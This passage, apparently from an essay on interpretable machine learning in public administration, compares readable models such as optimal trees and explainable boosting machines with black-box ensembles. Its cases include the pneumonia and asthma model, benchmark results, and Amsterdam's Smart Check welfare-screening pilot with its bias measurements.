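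Rudin also suggests that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains an accurate model simple enough for people to read. Rudin acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, and an agency can find out whether it holds for its own data only by searching for such a model.

The next premise is that any explanation must sometimes misdescribe the model. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and the agency could discard the original. If one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, people can't trust any of them. This is a good objection to surrogate trees and LIME, which imitate the model, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which an analyst can check by rescoring a single altered record.

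Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer, because even a true counterfactual shows very little of the model's rule. Officials also need to combine a score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could learn it from a published list of inputs, but they would still have to guess how much to adjust the score.

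Clerical errors are also more likely with complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. With 15 inputs, the figure is 14 percent. This is an argument for using fewer inputs, since a readable model with 130 of them would have the same problem.

Defenders of secret models say publishing a rule helps people cheat. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who raise their credit score also become better borrowers. The reply is less convincing for fraud detection, because someone who learns that owning several garages raises suspicion can register the garages in another name.

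Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) also want policy on high-risk uses to distinguish built-in from post-hoc explainability. However, all three work for a company that develops machine learning technology and have a commercial interest in the question.

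### Trees and rule lists that are as small as possible

Ordinary software grows a decision tree one split at a time and never reconsiders an earlier choice. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

The analyst chooses λ, the smallest reduction in the error rate that justifies an extra leaf. Suppose the scores in the toy model are the true rates of irregularities, so 44 of the 100 people have an irregular case. A tree with no questions clears everyone and is wrong about those 44. Asking about the missed appointment cuts the errors to 16, and also asking about the move cuts them to 12. With λ = 0.01, the error rate plus λ for each leaf comes to 0.45, 0.18 and 0.15, so the tree with both questions is best. With λ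 = 0.05, the totals are 0.49, 0.26 and 0.27, so the tree that asks only about the appointment is best. The agency would then review the ten people who missed an appointment but did not move, although seven of them have no irregularity.

Finding the best tree or list is computationally hard because the number of candidates is enormous. CORELS, the program that produced the three rules for predicting reoffending, uses theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot be the best. It found the provably best list for that dataset in under a minute, but larger problems can take much longer.

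Rudin sees the fragility of single trees as an advantage, because experts can pick the most sensible of several equally accurate trees. However, an agency can also pick the tree that is easiest to defend.

Some models are too long to read in full but still provide a short reason for each refusal. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred rules, such as "at least one recent late payment and a high share of late accounts". A refused applicant needs to see only one rule that applies. That rule is a sufficient reason for the refusal, and nobody has to compute it afterwards. Approved applicants get no such short explanation, but they seldom need one.

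### How an explainable boosting machine works

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) keeps the small trees of gradient boosting but normally allows each tree to use only one variable. The trees for a variable then add up to a single curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give the formula as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of variables. The function g puts the probability on a scale where contributions can be added, usually log-odds. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe how the software trains the curves, and the pair tables come last:

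1. Divide each variable's values into bins with about the same number of people in each, and set every curve to zero.
2. Fit a shallow tree to the current errors using only the first variable. Multiply its results by a small number, such as 0.01, and add them to that variable's curve.
3. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the next variable. After the last one, return to the first, and repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.
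4. Find the pairs of variables that best explain the remaining errors, and add a table for each of the top few.

The small steps stop the order of the variables from mattering. If the EBM adds up probabilities directly in the toy population, everyone starts at the average of 0.44. People who missed an appointment have an average rate of 0.78, which is 0.34 higher, but the first step raises their scores by only 0.0034 and lowers everyone else's by the same amount. Then the move gets a similar small step. After a few thousand rounds, the curves settle at plus or minus 0.25 for the appointment and plus or minus 0.15 for the move. If training took one full-sized step for each variable instead, the appointment would get 0.34 by going first, and the move would get only about 0.10.

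With these two curves alone, someone who missed an appointment but did not move would score 0.54 and face a review, although their true rate is 0.3; the pair table corrects this error.

| Person has | Starting value | Appointment | Move | Pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.44 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.06 | 0.90 |
| Only the missed appointment | 0.44 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
| Only the move | 0.44 | −0.25 | +0.15 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
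| Neither | 0.44 | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.06 | 0.10 |

These contributions are exact because they are the numbers the model adds up, so they require no background data or sampling. An official can also read from a variable's curve what a different value would have contributed. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that the curve is a series of steps because the software uses bins and trees.

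An exact contribution can still mislead. The person who only moved gets +0.15 for the move, but would score 0.10 with or without it, because the pair table cancels the difference. A letter that mentioned only the +0.15 would be wrong in the same way as one based on SHAP. The same four scores could also come from different components, for example 0.1 for everyone, 0.2 more for a missed appointment and another 0.6 if both facts are present. Rescoring the record is therefore still necessary.

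An EBM also becomes hard to read as a whole if it has too many terms. An official could understand any one of 315 curves for a model like Rotterdam's, but would struggle to keep them all in mind.

### Boosting with monotonic constraints

If an agency needs a full ensemble, it can at least rule out some absurd results. A monotonic constraint ensures that the score never falls, or never rises, as a chosen variable increases. The software rejects any split on that variable that would break the rule, and limits the leaf values below each split so that later splits can't break it. Since every tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too.

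The credit model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. A constraint that a larger loan never improves the chance of approval would have prevented this. Constraints also make counterfactuals more useful. Under a similar constraint on missed appointments, if someone with four would have avoided a review with two, they would also have avoided it with one or none, as long as the rest of their record stayed the same.

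A constraint guarantees the direction of an effect but doesn't show its size or which other facts it depends on, so the agency still needs a post-hoc explanation for each person. The agency also has to be sure the direction is right. For example, it can't safely constrain the effect of the number of messages a person sends to the office if more messages can mean either confusion or diligence.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

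In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

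A less accurate method produced readable rules, and one of these was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. If a model had used this pattern to send such patients home, some of them could have died. The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they didn't know what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

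Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained the type of model that EBMs implement on 14,199 of these patients. It had 46 curves and ten pair tables, and its AUC of 0.858 was slightly better than a random forest's 0.846 and a boosted model's 0.849. The asthma curve again pointed the wrong way, and the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain probably did too, since those conditions may also have led to earlier or more aggressive treatment. The heart rate curve exposed a quirk in the records, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91 percent of patients because nobody had measured it or it was assumed to be normal.

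Doctors can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve. This may not remove the whole effect, because related variables such as wheezing could account for part of it.

A partial dependence plot of a forest could also have shown the asthma effect, and the later team already knew about it, so the case doesn't prove that only a readable model can reveal such a defect. The readable model's advantage is that a doctor who checks all 56 of its graphs has seen everything the model does.

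The doctor also has to know what the model is for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under normal care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. A welfare model that accurately predicts whom caseworkers used to suspect has a similar weakness, because its curves would look the same whether or not the suspicions were justified.

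### Accuracy and understanding in two policy tasks

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested Rudin's claims on two public-policy tasks. One was to find Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, and the other was to find Seattle-area homes worth at least $645,000 for tax assessors to inspect. In both, the authority could act on only a quarter of cases. The table shows how often each model was right overall and among the quarter of cases it scored highest.

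| Model | Pupils, all (%) | Pupils, top quarter (%) | Homes, all (%) | Homes, top quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Random forest | 87 | 70 | 89 | 78 |
| Logistic regression | 88 | 77 | 88 | 75 |
| Single decision tree | 82 | 58 | 86 | 78 |

For homes, XGBoost was 7 percentage points better than the best readable model in the top quarter of the ranking, the only part that assessors would use. This is the most important difference between the models, and overall accuracy hides it. If it held for all 21,613 homes, XGBoost would produce about 380 additional useful inspections. For pupils, logistic regression did just as well as XGBoost. The study included neither EBMs nor optimal trees, so it probably overstates how much accuracy an agency would lose by using a readable model.

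Bell and colleagues then asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property to use the models. Each participant saw one readable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and a random forest with or without SHAP values. Everyone also received a ranking of the variables. Participants had to predict the model's output for a pupil or a home, and then name the variable that affected its predictions most overall.

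Participants did no better with readable models than with the forest. For predictions about pupils, they predicted outputs best with the forest without SHAP, and for predictions about homes, with the forest and SHAP. They were worst at naming the main variable when they had the decision tree, because many chose the variable at the top of the tree or in one of its final boxes. They also found the readable models more confusing.

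This is good evidence that showing people a tree diagram does not make them understand it, but weaker evidence on whether a readable model produces better reasons. Neither task asked participants to find an error or work out what would have changed the result. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the main variable confused some people, who thought it concerned the particular pupil or home they were shown. A welfare recipient also needs to understand only the path that applied to them, not the whole tree.

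### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons include EBMs, but their results differ on how far behind EBMs are. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods with Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate who will win. In one of its rankings, a tuned EBM scored 1,236 and a tuned CatBoost model scored 1,475. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means CatBoost should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

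Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the average AUC on 24 real datasets was 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for EBMs, and XGBoost scored almost the same as EBMs. A method can therefore lose most comparisons by margins that few agencies could detect in their own data.

The margin is probably larger where three or more variables interact, because an EBM only models interactions between pairs. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) reports that, after 100 rounds of tuning, forests and boosted trees beat EBMs on three datasets with such interactions. With little tuning the result can reverse, because the boosted models quickly started to fit noise in the training data and the EBMs did not. A small municipal team may be closer to the low-tuning case.

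Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate option for every table either. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, and it can use an agency's past cases to predict new ones without further training. In 2025, *TabArena* ranked one such model, TabPFNv2, below LightGBM. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFNv2's successor, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan default datasets.

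This weakens the case for tree ensembles. An agency that cares only about accuracy may now prefer a foundation model, though it would lose TreeSHAP, the list of cut-offs and the exact searches for counterfactuals, which all depend on trees. An agency that rejects the foundation model to keep these exact explanations has already accepted some loss of accuracy, and should consider whether accepting slightly more would let it use a model it can read.

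### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model, Smart Check, on real welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019 to take over the first screening, in which caseworkers decide which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was an EBM with 15 variables and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

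The variables included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city dropped some of the original variables after criticism from the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

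The training data had some of the same weaknesses as Rotterdam's. They came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

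Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch (%) | Non-Dutch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

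The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each training case. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

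In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives April to July.) This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

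Anyone reading the model could see that gender was not an input, and how much each of the 15 facts added to a score. The journalists read it to see how it would assess an invented applicant. But nobody could have found the bias in the curves, because whether women are wrongly flagged more often than men depends on how the 15 facts are distributed among women and men, and on whose applications actually contain errors. The model that passed the second test was apparently the same one that failed in the pilot. If so, the different results must have come from the applicants, the way staff judged their files, or chance.

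Chance could explain part of the difference between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged. That difference of 18 is within the margin of error of about 25. The city could have waited for more data, as the project manager wanted, but the model's failure to do better than caseworkers was already a good reason to stop.

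The Algorithm Register entry still lists, among the model's advantages, more equal treatment and better selection than by staff. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city gave up on a pilot that showed neither advantage.

### When to use a readable model, an ensemble or no model

Rudin's weaker proposal is a sensible first step for any public body. It takes little effort to train an EBM and a small tree alongside the ensemble and compare all three on a fresh random sample of fully checked cases. If the difference in performance is within the margin of error, the body should use the readable model, provided that its variables mean something to the people affected and are few enough to check. A readable model matters most when being selected is itself a burden, as with a home visit, because people then have the most reason to ask why they were selected.

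A constrained ensemble is easier to justify when it really is more accurate than a readable model and missing a case does serious harm. For example, when an agency chooses which homes to inspect for lead, a missed hazard can injure a child, while a needless inspection takes an hour. The agency should still limit the number of variables, fix the direction of a variable's effect where that direction is beyond dispute, and check each reason before giving it to anyone.

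Some tasks suit neither kind of model. If the records show only whom officials suspected, a readable model will reproduce those suspicions, though its rules will be easier to see. If the wrongdoing an agency is looking for is rare, most of the people it selects will have done nothing wrong. At the 3 percent fraud rate that Amsterdam's Participation Council cited, a model that found fraud three times as often as random selection would still wrongly flag 91 of every 100 people it selected. If a pilot shows no improvement over caseworkers or a random draw, the agency has little to justify the cost and the intrusion.

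However, selection without a model can also be unfair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch citizens, according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.
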